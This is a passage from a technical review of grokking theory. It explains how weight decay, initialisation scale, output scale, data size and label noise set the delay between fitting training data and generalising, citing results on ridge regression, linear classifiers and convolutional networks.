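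Weight decay can still make a network leave the lazy regime sooner, because it shrinks every weight even when that doesn't help to fit the data. In the transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) finds that training with weight decay has a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the feature-learning one. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds the same order in a simpler model, which first fits the data with many small coefficients and later switches sharply to a few large ones that generalise.

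### The pattern of the random start and its size

The direction of each neuron's random starting weights determines which training points the neuron is active on and which centre it leans towards. The size of the starting weights determines how many steps pass before the updates can change those directions.

In the network of Xu and colleagues, the size and direction of the starting weights can be varied independently. If all starting weights are ten times as large, each neuron is still active on the same points and slightly aligned with the same centre, but the updates need about ten times as many steps to become as large as the starting weights. If the weights are instead redrawn at the same size, different neurons are aligned with each centre, but the timing hardly changes.

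The starting alignment is only of order 1/√p, but Refinetti and colleagues' equations would not capture the start of learning if it were set to zero. In the quadratic task, *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* finds that a neuron's alignment with β first grows like exp(3bt/2) when α is small and data are plentiful. The loss starts to fall after a time of about (2/(3b)) ln(1/(αA₀)), where A₀ is the starting alignment. Because of the logarithm, multiplying p by 100, which makes a typical A₀ ten times smaller, adds only about 1.5/b to this time. Kumar and colleagues added a small part of the known solution to the random starting weights, and even a little of it removed the early rise in test loss.

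Larger starting weights lengthen the delay in some models but not in all. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) found that the delay between the rises in training and test accuracy grew nearly linearly with the scale of the starting weights, much as the XOR calculation would suggest. But Gning and Dohmatob study a model in which the informative coordinate reaches the output through a product of two trained weights. If both start near zero, they receive only tiny updates, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Without weight decay, the time for the informative contribution to grow to half its final value is proportional to ln((1 − θ₀)/θ₀), where θ₀ is its starting value as a fraction of the final one. Lowering θ₀ from 0.1 to 0.001 roughly triples this time. The network of Xu and colleagues avoids this slow start because its output weights are fixed at ±1/√m.

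### Where the lazy-to-rich account fails

A network can memorise first without being lazy. When Xu and colleagues start with tiny weights, each neuron's weights after one step consist almost entirely of the update, which is the opposite of lazy training. The network is nearly linear in its input at that point because the bends of many neurons cancel, not because its weights have stayed near their starting values. Gning and Dohmatob's model also has a delay without weight decay, which they explain without any change in a neural tangent kernel. The weights on the noise coordinates settle quickly, while the informative coordinate gains influence slowly because its signal is weak. They suggest that the change from lazy to rich training may be one case of this separation between fast and slow learning.

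Taken strictly, the account also predicts that features stay the same until test accuracy starts to rise. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Speeds of Learning* on modular addition, on combining permutations and on a parity task. They measured how many random directions of the last hidden layer are needed to keep the classes linearly separable. This number falls as the features improve, and it fell gradually throughout training. About 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% of the fall on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise.

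This rules out a sudden switch from fixed to changing features. It is weaker evidence against the idea that useful features arrive late, since at least half of the improvement on test data came after test accuracy had begun to rise. The share that came earlier also includes changes from before the network had fitted its training data. The output scale can also be varied continuously, and Kumar and colleagues' experiments show delays of every length between none and very long.

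The delay in the handwritten-digit example requires starting weights more than four times the usual size and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available training images. Chou and colleagues found that the hidden features got worse early in this run and that the output layer overfitted the training images. The final test accuracy was only about 80%. With standard starting weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared. They concluded that the delayed rise comes from a poor training set-up, not from real improvement in the features. Kumar and colleagues removed this delay by using a smaller output scale, which shows that a smaller scale can compensate for a bad start but is weak evidence about how networks grok in general.

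For transformers, the change to feature learning may come too early to explain the delay. Kumar and colleagues found that their transformer quickly diverged from its linearised version but still grokked later. They therefore describe the change from lazy to rich training as a sufficient but not necessary cause of delayed generalisation. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) likewise starts its analysis at memorisation and assumes that rich features already exist by then. In its experiments, the weights moved by a further 70% of their length between memorisation and generalisation. The paper calls the two theories compatible, but if its assumption about the timing is right, leaving the lazy regime cannot determine how long this later stage lasts.

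Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, tested the effect of output scale by training two-layer networks on modular addition while holding the total size of the weights fixed. Under the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to many classes, holding the weights 15% larger increased the time to generalise from 3,675 to 12,600 steps for addition modulo 59. Larger weights produce larger outputs, so Truong then divided the outputs by a constant before computing the loss. When this returned the outputs to their original size, 83% of the added delay disappeared, as did 89% of the added delay in a second task. The time to memorise hardly changed.

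This result supports the idea that output scale controls the delay, but it suggests a different mechanism. Truong attributes the delay to saturation, which does not require a fixed kernel. When the outputs are large, the loss on points that the network already fits is almost zero, so those points barely change the weights. Under squared error, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, the same increase in weight size multiplied the time to generalise by only 1.7 to 1.9, and output size did not explain the effect.

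In Kumar and colleagues' two-layer experiments, which use squared error, changing the output scale α changes the delay. This does not contradict Truong's finding, because the experimenter sets α before training, while Truong measures the size of the outputs when the network generalises. A network trained with squared error can have a large α and still end with outputs the same size as its targets.

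## How long does the delay last, and what sets its length?

The theorem for the XOR mixture gives a fitting time of one step but does not determine how long the delay lasts. Xu, Vardi and Safran study ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. They bound the fitting time from above and the generalisation time from below, and they prove that the test loss eventually falls. Their model learns no features, and its delay is the time weight decay takes to remove the random starting weights.

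### Noise that the data cannot reach

The model has a single weight vector w and predicts the number ⟨w, x⟩ for an input x with p coordinates, which may also be fixed features computed from a raw input. The labels follow a rule of the same form without noise, yᵢ = ⟨w*, xᵢ⟩, so a perfect w exists. Each starting weight is a random draw with mean 0 and variance ω². One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with weight decay, is

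w ← (1 − ηλ) w − (η/n) Σᵢ ⟨w − w*, xᵢ⟩ xᵢ.

The sum is a combination of training points, so it never moves w in directions perpendicular to all of them. If p is larger than n, there are at least p − n such directions, and only the factor (1 − ηλ) changes w along them. The training loss doesn't depend on this part of w, because its inner product with every training point is zero. But a new point usually has a component along these directions, so whatever remains of the random initial weights there adds a random error to each prediction.

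The weights therefore change at two speeds. Along the directions that the data span, the error shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ηκ/n − ηλ per step, where κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n-by-n matrix of inner products between training points. Along the other directions, the noise shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ. If λ is much smaller than κ/n, the model fits its training data long before the noise is gone.

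Xu, Vardi and Safran prove bounds on the training and test times for inputs of bounded length. Their main theorem holds for any training loss level ε and any test loss level c ≥ ε. If λ is small enough and p exceeds n by a large enough margin, then with high probability the training loss stays below ε after a number of steps proportional to n/(ηκ), while the test loss stays above c for a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). If n is also large enough, the test loss eventually falls below ε. Only the second time depends on λ, so reducing λ can make the delay arbitrarily long.

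When the target is zero, they also prove an upper limit on the size of the weights that shrinks at the same rate as the lower limit on the test loss, (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ after t steps. In that case, the lower limit gives the actual rate at which the test loss falls.

### A worked example

For Gaussian inputs with variance 1/p in each coordinate, and the same threshold ε for both losses, the bounds simplify to

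fitting time ≤ n ln(14pω²/ε) / (2ηκ),

generalisation time ≥ ln((p − n)ω²/(8pε)) / (2.02ηλ).

The default experiment has n = 100 training points, p = 1,000 features, ω² = 1, λ = 10⁻⁴, η = 1 and ε = 0.01. Nobody has an exact formula for κ at finite sizes, but as n and p grow in proportion, a classical result on random matrices gives its limit as (1 − √(n/p))², or 0.47 here. With κ ≈ 0.47, the model fits its training data by about step 1,500 and can't generalise before about step 12,000.

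Both numbers are cautious. About 900 of the 1,000 units of squared starting weight lie in directions that the data don't reach, so the test loss after fitting is roughly 0.9(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ, plus 0.001 for the target. This falls below 0.01 at about step 23,000. The proof gives about half that because it allows for an unusually short starting vector and for errors that combine in the least favourable way. A similar estimate for the training loss, using typical eigenvalues instead of the smallest one, puts the fitting time at around 200 steps. The delay in a typical run would then be about a hundred times as long as the fitting.

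In this example, crossing the generalisation threshold shows only that the model has lost the effect of its random initialisation, not that it has learned the target. The target vector w* has length 1 and the inputs have length about 1 in 1,000 dimensions, so the true outputs have an average square of only 0.001. A model that always answered zero would therefore have a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The 100 training points determine only about a tenth of the squared length of w*, so the final test loss is about 0.0009, hardly better than always answering zero.

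The theorem's guarantee that the model eventually learns the target does not apply to the default experiment, which has too little data. With the constants in the proof, ε = 0.01 requires more than 46 million training points and even more features. The two time bounds do hold for the default experiment, apart from the approximate value of κ.

### Which settings lengthen the delay

The table shows how the simplified bounds change when one setting varies and the others keep their default values. All entries use the asymptotic value of κ.

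| Setting | Fitted by step | No generalisation before step |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Weight decay λ = 10⁻⁵ | 1,500 | 120,000 |
| Training points n = 50 | 590 | 12,200 |
| Training points n = 200 | 4,600 | 11,400 |
| Features p = 10,000 | 1,000 | 12,500 |
| Starting variance ω² = 100 | 2,000 | 34,800 |

Weight decay, λ, has the largest effect. The generalisation time is proportional to 1/λ, while the bound on the fitting time does not depend on λ. At λ = 10⁻³, the lower bound on the generalisation time drops to about 1,200 steps, which is below the upper bound on the fitting time, so the theorem no longer proves any delay.

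Fewer training points also lengthen the delay, because the model fits a small sample sooner while the time needed to remove the noise hardly changes. The number of features barely affects either time once it is well above n.

A larger random initialisation lengthens both times, but only logarithmically. Each tenfold increase in ω² adds about 250 steps to the bound on the fitting time and about 11,400 to the bound on the generalisation time. Both bounds are inversely proportional to the step size η, so changing η changes the number of steps in the delay but not the ratio between the two times.

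In simulations by Xu, Vardi and Safran, the measured times followed the bounds for λ, n, p and ω². The test loss declined smoothly throughout the delay. A plateau and sudden rise appeared only in accuracy, when they counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below 0.01. This is the threshold effect that Levi and colleagues described. The delay was about as long when they added noise to the training labels, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

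They also trained two-layer ReLU networks. In one set of runs, only the output weights trained, so the 10,000 hidden neurons were fixed features and the model was still linear in its trained weights. The target was a single ReLU neuron, which such a network can approximate closely but not match exactly. Less weight decay again delayed generalisation, and fewer training points again made fitting faster. A larger random initialisation raised the test loss during the delay but did not make the delay much longer, which differs from the bounds.

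In another set of runs, both layers of a 1,000-neuron network were trained on 50 points with 50 coordinates each. The two times changed with the settings in the same directions as in ridge regression. This evidence is limited because the target was the zero function, which a network can reach by shrinking all its weights. The runs therefore show how long weight decay takes to shrink a randomly initialised network's output to zero, but not how long a network takes to learn a pattern.

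In the linear case, starting all weights at zero also avoids the delay. Xu, Vardi and Safran point out that, for small λ, training with weight decay eventually reaches the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Gradient descent without weight decay reaches the same vector directly if all weights start at zero. With nonzero starting weights, the delay is the time weight decay takes to remove their effect.

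### From one solution to another in nonlinear networks

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove a related result for homogeneous networks, where multiplying all weights by a positive factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained is one example. The starting weights are α times their usual size, with α large, and weight decay is small.

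Early in training, such a network is lazy and fits its data with a kernel solution. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to exp(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate η. After a time of about (ln α)/λ, the weights have shrunk to ordinary size and the lazy approximation fails. The network then moves towards a solution with small weights in regression, or a large margin between the classes in classification.

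The change is quick compared with the wait before it. For large enough α, the network is still at the kernel solution at 99% of the time (ln α)/λ and can have left it by 101%. For α = 10, λ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 1, (ln α)/λ is about 23,000 steps. That matches the estimate for ridge regression, where the noise also had to shrink about tenfold before the test loss crossed its threshold.

This theorem describes which solutions the network visits and establishes less about test error. Xu, Vardi and Safran point out that the late phase only leads to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a smallest-norm or largest-margin solution. Such a point need not be the best solution, so the theorem does not by itself imply that the network generalises late. They similarly object that *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* does not prove that the early solution generalises badly or the late one well.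 Another general analysis they cite gives the same time scale for the second phase, 1/(ηλ).

They tried to close this gap by proving that a two-layer network overfits when its hidden weights learn the zero function, but could not. Each neuron in a wide lazy network provably stays close to its starting weights. However, this does not prove that the test error stays high, because the small changes in thousands of neurons add up and might bring the output on new points close to zero as well.

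In these results, the delay grows with the logarithm of the weights' starting size, because weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed percentage at each step. Without weight decay, the delay can grow in proportion to the starting size, as in the XOR network. It is therefore hard to compare delays between experiments without knowing both the starting size and the weight decay.

### Directions that the training loss hardly counts

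A delay can also arise in linear models without weight decay. Levi and colleagues consider linear regression with more training points than dimensions, so the data span every direction and the model eventually learns the target exactly. In some directions, though, the training points vary little, and error there adds little to the training loss and produces only a weak gradient. New points vary equally in all directions, so the same error counts fully in the test loss.

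When n and p are large, the least covered direction has a variance of (1 − √r)² in the sample, where r = p/n. Late in training, both losses shrink like exp(−4η(1 − √r)²t), and the test loss is larger than the training loss by a constant factor of 1/(1 − √r)². The delay is the time the test loss needs to make up this factor,

−ln(1 − √r) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

With η = 0.01, the formula gives about 40 steps for r = 0.1, about 720 for r = 0.5 and about 56,000 for r = 0.9. As r approaches 1, the delay grows roughly like 1/(1 − r)², with an additional logarithmic factor. When r exceeds 1, some directions are missing from the data, and without weight decay the test loss never reaches zero.

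This formula is asymptotic. It assumes that the starting error is spread evenly over all directions, uses the limiting distribution of the sample's variances, and drops terms that matter only early in training. Without adjusting any parameter, Levi and colleagues nevertheless found that their calculated loss curves closely matched simulations with 1,000 dimensions.

Amir reduces the same mechanism to two directions and proves exact statements about it. A linear model starts from zero and has a fixed kernel with two eigenvalues, a large one κ₁ and a small one κ₂. The training labels contain a component a₁ along the fast direction and a₂ along the slow one. The test output depends only on the slow direction, multiplied by a factor c. Training and test loss at time t are then

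½(a₁² exp(−2κ₁t) + a₂² exp(−2κ₂t)) and ½c²a₂² exp(−2κ₂t).

If a₂ is small, the training loss can fall below its threshold while the model has learned almost nothing along the slow direction. With a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.1, c = 10, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.001, the training loss reaches 0.01 by time 2.3, but the test loss starts at 0.5 and doesn't reach 0.005 until time 2,303. For small κ₂ the delay is proportional to 1/κ₂, so it can be arbitrarily long even though the kernel and features never change.

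In this example the test loss still declines smoothly from the start. Amir therefore builds a classification version in which accuracy also jumps. Test inputs z lie between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, the correct class is the sign of z, and the model's score at time t is

z(1 − 2exp(−κ₂t)) + ¼exp(−κ₁t).

The factor in brackets is the same for every test point and changes sign at time (ln 2)/κ₂. The prediction has the wrong sign at nearly every test point before then and the right sign at every point afterwards. The second term makes this time differ only slightly between points, because it has almost vanished by then. With κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.01, accuracy goes from 0% to 100% around time 69, within an interval shorter than 10⁻¹². The test loss falls smoothly from about 4.7 to 1.2 before that interval and barely changes during it.

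Amir presents this as an existence result and doesn't claim that neural networks arrange their outputs in this way. The construction is special because the model begins by misclassifying every test point instead of performing at chance. But the result rules out the common inference that a long delay followed by an abrupt rise in accuracy is evidence that the network's features changed.

### Near the edge of separability

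Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, find a long delay in linear classification with the logistic loss. Their data form two clusters with opposite labels, where one coordinate gives the class exactly and p others contain only noise. The test accuracy is Φ(θ/(σ‖w‖)). As in Gning and Dohmatob's model, θ is the informative contribution and w is the vector of noise weights. The added factor σ is the noise level relative to the distance of the cluster centres from the origin.

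Long-run accuracy depends on the noise in the training set. Suppose each point's noise vector is multiplied by its label. If some plane through the origin has all the resulting vectors on one side, the model can fit every training label from noise alone. θ and w then keep growing together, and accuracy levels off below 100%. If there is no such plane, w settles at a finite length while θ continues to grow, and accuracy approaches 100%.

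By a theorem from 1962, the probability that such a plane exists equals the chance of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The tosses give about n/2 heads, so a large sample almost certainly has such a plane if p/n is above ½ and almost certainly has none if it is below ½.

The delay appears when p/n is just below ½. The noise can then nearly separate the training points, so w grows very long before it settles. θ grows only like ln t, because the logistic loss gives ever weaker gradients on points the model already fits. Reaching 90% accuracy requires θ to exceed 1.28σ‖w‖, so the time this takes is roughly exponential in the final value of σ‖w‖. Beck and colleagues prove that the final length of w tends to infinity as p/n approaches ½ from below.

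Arbitrarily long delays also need large σ. When σ is large, the noise weights quickly reach their final length, before θ has grown much. When σ is small, the noise weights and θ grow together and accuracy is good early on. In simulations with 40,000 training points and σ = 5, a clear delay appeared only when p/n was close to ½. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the delay was already considerable at σ = 1.

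The results about the final solution and the length of w are theorems for gradient descent with vanishing step size. Their link to the delay's duration rests on an argument about the two growth rates, an exactly solvable model with two training points, and the simulations. If the informative coordinate is noisy, the delay persists but the final accuracy stays below 100%.

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally occurs close to the threshold where a model becomes able to fit its data perfectly. Ridge regression is a counterexample to the narrow version of this conjecture, because it has a provable delay with ten times as many features as training points, far from that threshold.

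A broader version of the conjecture fits better. In each of these models, the delay becomes infinite at a boundary beyond which the model never generalises. The boundary is at λ = 0 for ridge regression, at p/n = 1 for the linear regression of Levi and colleagues, at p/n = ½ for the model of Beck and colleagues, and at κ₂ = 0 for Amir's two directions. Near the boundary, the solution that generalises is only slightly preferred over the one that doesn't, so training moves towards it slowly. But this version is harder to test, because it doesn't specify where the boundary lies in a new problem.

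### A bias term that fades slowly

The delay in one recent model does not come from a nearby boundary of this kind. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) study a linear classifier with score ⟨w, x⟩ + b, where b is a bias term. The classes are separable with a fixed gap, and the best boundary passes through the origin, so the ideal bias is zero.

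Vedantam and colleagues use an exponential loss, which late in training depends almost entirely on the support vectors, the training points closest to the boundary. If one class has more support vectors, the boundary shifts away from that class, and they prove that b converges to a fixed nonzero value, roughly half the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers of support vectors. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ grows only like ln t, this distance shrinks very slowly, and new points between the learned boundary and the correct one remain misclassified.

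In two-dimensional simulations with balanced classes, the bias stayed near zero at first, moved away from zero as the support vectors came to dominate, and then levelled off. When one class had a third more support vectors than the other, the formula predicted a bias of 0.144, and the measured bias was about 0.14. With equal numbers of support vectors, there was no delay.

The apparent length of the delay depends almost entirely on where the test points are. When they were spread over the whole square, which has sides of length 10, accuracy reached 100% within about 100 passes through the data. When they were within 0.01 of the correct boundary, accuracy fell back to 50% and, in the most unbalanced cases, recovered only after about a million passes. Vedantam and colleagues say they "do not observe grokking in its usual form".

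They also prove a lower bound on the generalisation time that is exponential in the size of the final bias, but this bound is weak in their own experiments. Its exponent is at most the final bias, so a bias of 0.144 guarantees a delay of little more than one step. The theorem explains why a larger imbalance should lengthen the delay, but only the simulations show that the delay is long.

In a deeper network that distinguished handwritten 4s from 9s, the bias of the output neuron followed the support vectors as predicted, but the effect was too small to matter for ordinary test images. Test accuracy was close to 100% throughout, so there was no delay.

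### Why training curves cannot date generalisation

Ridge regression shows that an engineer can't decide from the training loss alone whether to continue a run whose test error is at chance. Suppose two runs use the same data, and their starting weights differ only in directions perpendicular to all training points. Their training losses are identical at every step, because the training loss does not depend on the weights in those directions. If one run starts with no noise there, its test loss falls as soon as it has fitted the data. The other run, with the default noise, needs about 23,000 steps. The total size of the weights would distinguish the two runs, but it has to be measured separately.

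Amir proves that adding such measurements doesn't solve the problem in general. No function of the training loss, the size of the weights, the eigenvalues of the training kernel and the training gradient determines the generalisation time for every test set. The proof uses a linear model with two weights, trained from zero on two perpendicular inputs. The weights move in a straight line towards the solution. If the test set is a single point in the direction of that movement, with label +1, the model classifies it correctly from the start. If the point lies in the opposite direction with the same label, the model always misclassifies it, even though every quantity measured in training is the same in both cases.

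The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a formula that works for all test distributions. In the failing case, the test label contradicts the linear rule behind the training labels, so training on those data should not be expected to produce it. A formula is still possible for test points that come from the same source as the training points. The bounds for ridge regression, for example, predict a delay from λ, η, ω, n and p because they also assume how new inputs vary in the directions that the training data miss.

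## Can test error stay at chance for good, or rise again?

Longer training lowers the test error only if the training set contains enough information about the signal. For a simple convolutional network, Kou and colleagues found a threshold for this that depends on the number of examples, the input dimension and the length of the signal, but not on the number of training steps.

### A ratio that more training does not change

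The data are the two-patch images from the beginning of this report. One patch holds yμ, and the other holds random noise with standard deviation s in each of p coordinates. Each neuron responds to the two patches separately and adds the responses. Half the neurons have positive output weights and half have negative ones, and only the hidden weights are trained. A fraction q of the labels is wrong in both the training and test sets.

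Kou and colleagues prove that gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as one likes, however weak the signal is. The test error depends on the quantity

n‖μ‖⁴ / (s⁴p).

If n‖μ‖⁴/(s⁴p) is above a constant C₁, the test error is at most q + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂s⁴p)), which is close to q, the lowest possible value. If the ratio is below a smaller constant C₃, the test error is at least q + 0.1. Both bounds hold from the time the network has fitted its training data until a time limit that can be any polynomial in n, p, m and the inverse of the target loss, divided by the step size.

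A rough calculation shows where this quantity comes from. Suppose s = 1 and the network has fitted its training images, so that a neuron's response to each memorised noise patch is about 1. A noise patch has a squared length of about p, so the neuron's weight vector must contain about 1/p times each patch. Each update that adds some of an image's noise also adds a similar share of its signal, so the weight vector contains about n/p times μ. The neuron's response to the signal is then about n‖μ‖²/p. Its response to a new noise patch has a random sign and a typical size of √(n/p). The ratio of the signal response to this typical noise response is about √(n‖μ‖⁴/p).

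Further training increases the signal response and the scatter by about the same factor. As in the XOR network, neurons stay active on noise patches with a matching label, so the signal and the memorised noise keep growing in a fixed ratio, up to constants. Early stopping cannot help below the threshold because this ratio is no better at the start of training than at the end.

More data helps. With 200 examples, 40,000 dimensions and a signal of length 1, the quantity is 0.005, and the averaging classifier would have an error of about 47% on two clusters with 5% of labels flipped. Raising the quantity to 1 would take 40,000 examples.

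The theorem doesn't quite show that test error stays at chance forever. Its lower bound of q + 0.1 rules out a good classifier, but only the rough calculation gives an error near 50%, and only when the quantity is far below 1. The result also assumes training without weight decay and doesn't cover an unlimited number of steps.

Kou and colleagues tested the threshold with 20 training images, 10% flipped labels and signals of length 1 to 11 in 100 to 1,100 dimensions, so n‖μ‖⁴/p ranged from about 0.02 to 2,900. With a signal of length 5 in 100 dimensions, where this ratio is 125, the test error reached the optimum of 10% while the training loss went to zero.

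### The same threshold for XOR signals

In *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, Meng, Zou and Cao replace the signal patch with an XOR pattern. They find the same threshold up to constants, so the required amount of data grows with p and ‖μ‖ in the same way. Above the threshold, the test error is at most q plus an exponentially small term, and below it, the test error exceeds q by at least a constant. Xu and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the test error for the XOR mixture, which contains nearly the same quantity. Meng, Zou and Cao add a matching lower bound, although for a convolutional network. Their theorem describes the network at the end of training, so it does not show whether generalisation comes late.

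Their simulations support the threshold outside the theorem's conditions. They trained networks of 80 neurons on data where the angle between the two classes' signal directions was only about 37 degrees, whereas the theorem requires more than 60. In plots of n against p/‖μ‖⁴, settings with equal test accuracy lay along straight lines, as expected if accuracy depends only on n‖μ‖⁴/p.

For such small angles they prove a separate theorem, which assumes much larger starting weights, with ω roughly proportional to nm/p. Its condition for benign overfitting does not contain n. By the rough calculation above, the scatter then comes mainly from the leftover starting weights. Both these weights and the signal response are proportional to n, so extra data no longer improves the ratio.

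### A race between signal and noise

Cao and colleagues analysed a convolutional network with the activation max(0, z)ᵏ, where k is greater than 2. With this activation, a neuron learns faster the more strongly it already responds. Its responses to the signal and to the noise patches all start small and grow increasingly fast, and the first to become large fits the training data. The factors gᵢ then shrink, and the slower responses stop growing while they are still small.

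The two theorems contain the time each response needs, up to logarithms:

signal: m / (η ω^(k−2) ‖μ‖ᵏ),

noise: nm / (η ω^(k−2) (s√p)ᵏ).

The second time divided by the first is n(‖μ‖/(s√p))ᵏ, or n times the k-th power of the signal-to-noise ratio. A noise patch is usually much longer than μ, which favours memorising the noise, but all n images push the neuron towards μ while only one pushes it towards any given noise patch, which favours learning the signal. If the quotient is large, the network learns the signal and its test loss becomes small. If the quotient is small, the network memorises the noise, its response to the signal stays near its starting size, and its test loss stays at a constant level.

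For networks trained on the same data, the choice of activation can therefore determine whether they generalise. For 200 examples in 40,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, a ReLU network needs a signal of length about 3.8 to generalise, while a network with k = 3 needs about 34. With a signal of length 10, the ReLU network would generalise and the k = 3 network would only memorise. This comparison is approximate, partly because the theorem for k = 3 requires p to be at least of order m⁴n⁴.

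### Learning the pattern before the wrong labels

A ReLU network learns signal and noise at the same time, so it has no such race. But the signal strength still determines when the network fits the wrong labels. For an image with a flipped label, the signal pushes the output towards the true label with a strength of about n‖μ‖²/p, while the image's memorised noise pushes it towards the given label with a strength of about 1. Together, n‖μ‖²/p and n‖μ‖⁴/p determine the outcome. The table applies this to two clusters with opposite labels, again with n = 200, p = 40,000 and s = 1.

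| Length of μ | n‖μ‖²/p | n‖μ‖⁴/p | Order of fitting | Test error once all labels fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | All labels together, through noise | Close to chance |
| 10 | 0.5 | 50 | All labels together | Close to the optimum |
| 35 | 6.1 | 7,500 | Correct labels first, flipped ones later | Close to the optimum |

In the XOR mixture, the boundary between the last two rows occurs at longer cluster centres because opposite clusters partly cancel each other. This is why the network of Xu and colleagues fitted its flipped labels from the first step.

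Frei and colleagues, in *Random Feature Amplification*, consider XOR clusters with much longer centres. The noise in each point is shorter than its centre by a large constant factor, so in units of the scatter, ‖μ‖ is at least a large constant times √p. They run gradient descent for 1 + 1/(4η) steps, a number that does not grow with n or p. The network then predicts the true label of every training point, including those with flipped labels, so the training error equals the share of flipped labels. With test labels flipped at the same rate, the test error is at most q plus a term proportional to 1/√n. These results hold even if an adversary chooses which training labels to flip, as long as the share is small.

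This is the reverse of delayed generalisation, because the network learns the pattern while its training error is still well above zero. The first step aligns most neurons with a cluster centre, but the network also needs the later steps. Suppose the positive neurons pointed along ±(μ₁ + 100μ₂) and the negative neurons along ±μ₂. Each neuron would still separate one cluster from the opposite one, but the positive neurons would respond so strongly to the clusters at ±μ₂ that the network would mislabel those points. The proof shows that in the later steps the useful neurons grow along their own centres, while their components along the other class's centres stay small.

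The proof also depends on early stopping, which keeps the weights small and every gᵢ well above zero, so that the correctly labelled majority keeps steering the neurons. To see what happens later in training, Frei and colleagues trained a network of 400 neurons on data with 15% flipped labels. With many more examples than dimensions, test accuracy fell once the network began to fit the flipped labels. With many more dimensions than examples, it stayed at the optimum of 85%, even after the network had fitted all the training labels.

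When there are many more examples than dimensions, each example with a flipped label has others close to it. Fitting the wrong label also changes the predictions for those neighbours, so early stopping is valuable. When there are many more dimensions than examples, the points are nearly perpendicular, so fitting a wrong label has little effect on the predictions for other points and early stopping makes little difference.

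*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) studies the intermediate case, where n‖μ‖²/p is of order 1, in the convolutional model. The first stage of training lasts about nm/(ηs²p) steps, up to a constant factor. By the end of it, the signal outweighs the memorised noise, and the network predicts the true label of every training image, including those with flipped labels. As the training loss continues towards zero, the network also fits the flipped labels of a fixed share of those images, and the test error rises to at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. The paper offers this as a theoretical reason for early stopping. It also supports discarding training examples with a high loss, because these are the mislabelled ones at the end of the first stage.

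The rise depends on an unusual test set. Each test image contains the noise patch of a random training image plus some new noise, to imitate irrelevant details that recur in real data. If the patch comes from a training image with a flipped label that the network has memorised, it pushes the prediction towards that label, which is wrong for half of the test images that contain the patch. On images with entirely new noise, overfitting would probably be benign, because the paper assumes that ‖μ‖² is at least of order log n, which makes n‖μ‖⁴/p large and puts the setting on the benign side of Kou and colleagues' threshold. In this model, early stopping protects against memorised details that reappear in test images.

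On photographs, test loss can rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Kubo and colleagues trained networks of different depths with 30% wrong labels, and only the deepest, with six hidden layers, showed this pattern. Its test loss rose between about pass 100 and pass 7,000, while it was fitting the wrong labels, and then fell. The test loss of a network with two hidden layers rose and did not recover within a million passes. With four hidden layers, the loss neither rose nor had a second fall.

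All three networks eventually fitted the training data about equally well, so fitting the wrong labels alone did not cause the recovery. In the later layers of the deepest network, the average responses to correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class became increasingly different, which may have allowed it to store the wrong labels separately. But the responses in the network with four hidden layers separated to a similar degree, and its test error did not fall a second time. Stopping training when test error first rose would have prevented the recovery in one of these networks and avoided a lot of wasted training in another.

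### Overfitting long after learning

Montanari and Urbani calculate the whole course of a late rise in test error for a regression problem. Their network is

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

where σ is the activation. Both layers train, but each wⱼ keeps length 1, and all output weights start at the same value a₀. The inputs come from a single Gaussian cloud, and the target is y = φ(⟨u, x⟩) plus random noise with standard deviation τ. Such data are called single-index data, because the target depends on the input only through one hidden direction u. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, on half the mean squared error.

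The analysis first lets n and p grow with their ratio fixed, then lets m grow with n/(mp) fixed. In the main example n/(mp) is 0.3, or about three hidden weights per training point. To make the calculation possible, the analysis replaces each training point's error, as a function of the weights, with a random Gaussian function that has the same mean and covariance. The results therefore come from calculations in the style of theoretical physics and mostly lack rigorous proof.

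The first period lasts for a time t of order 1. Two numbers describe the network: the common output weight a and the alignment v = ⟨wⱼ, u⟩. They follow the equations

dv/dt = αa(1 − v²)[c′(v) − a v h′(v²)],

da/dt = α[c(v) − a h(v²)],

with α = n/(mp). Here h(r) is the average product of two neurons' responses when their weight vectors have inner product r, and c(v) is the average product of the target and a neuron's response. If the activation has the same form as the target, then c equals h, and the equations come to rest at a = v = 1, where every neuron points along u. Training and test error fall together to τ²/2, the lowest possible value.

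In the second period, for t between 1 and m, the output weights drift upwards by an amount proportional to t/m. The training error slowly falls below the test error, which hardly changes.

The third period begins when t is of order m. The output weights grow to order √m and the alignment v falls to order 1/√m, so the hidden neurons lose the direction they had learned. The training error goes to zero as the network fits the noise, and the test error rises.

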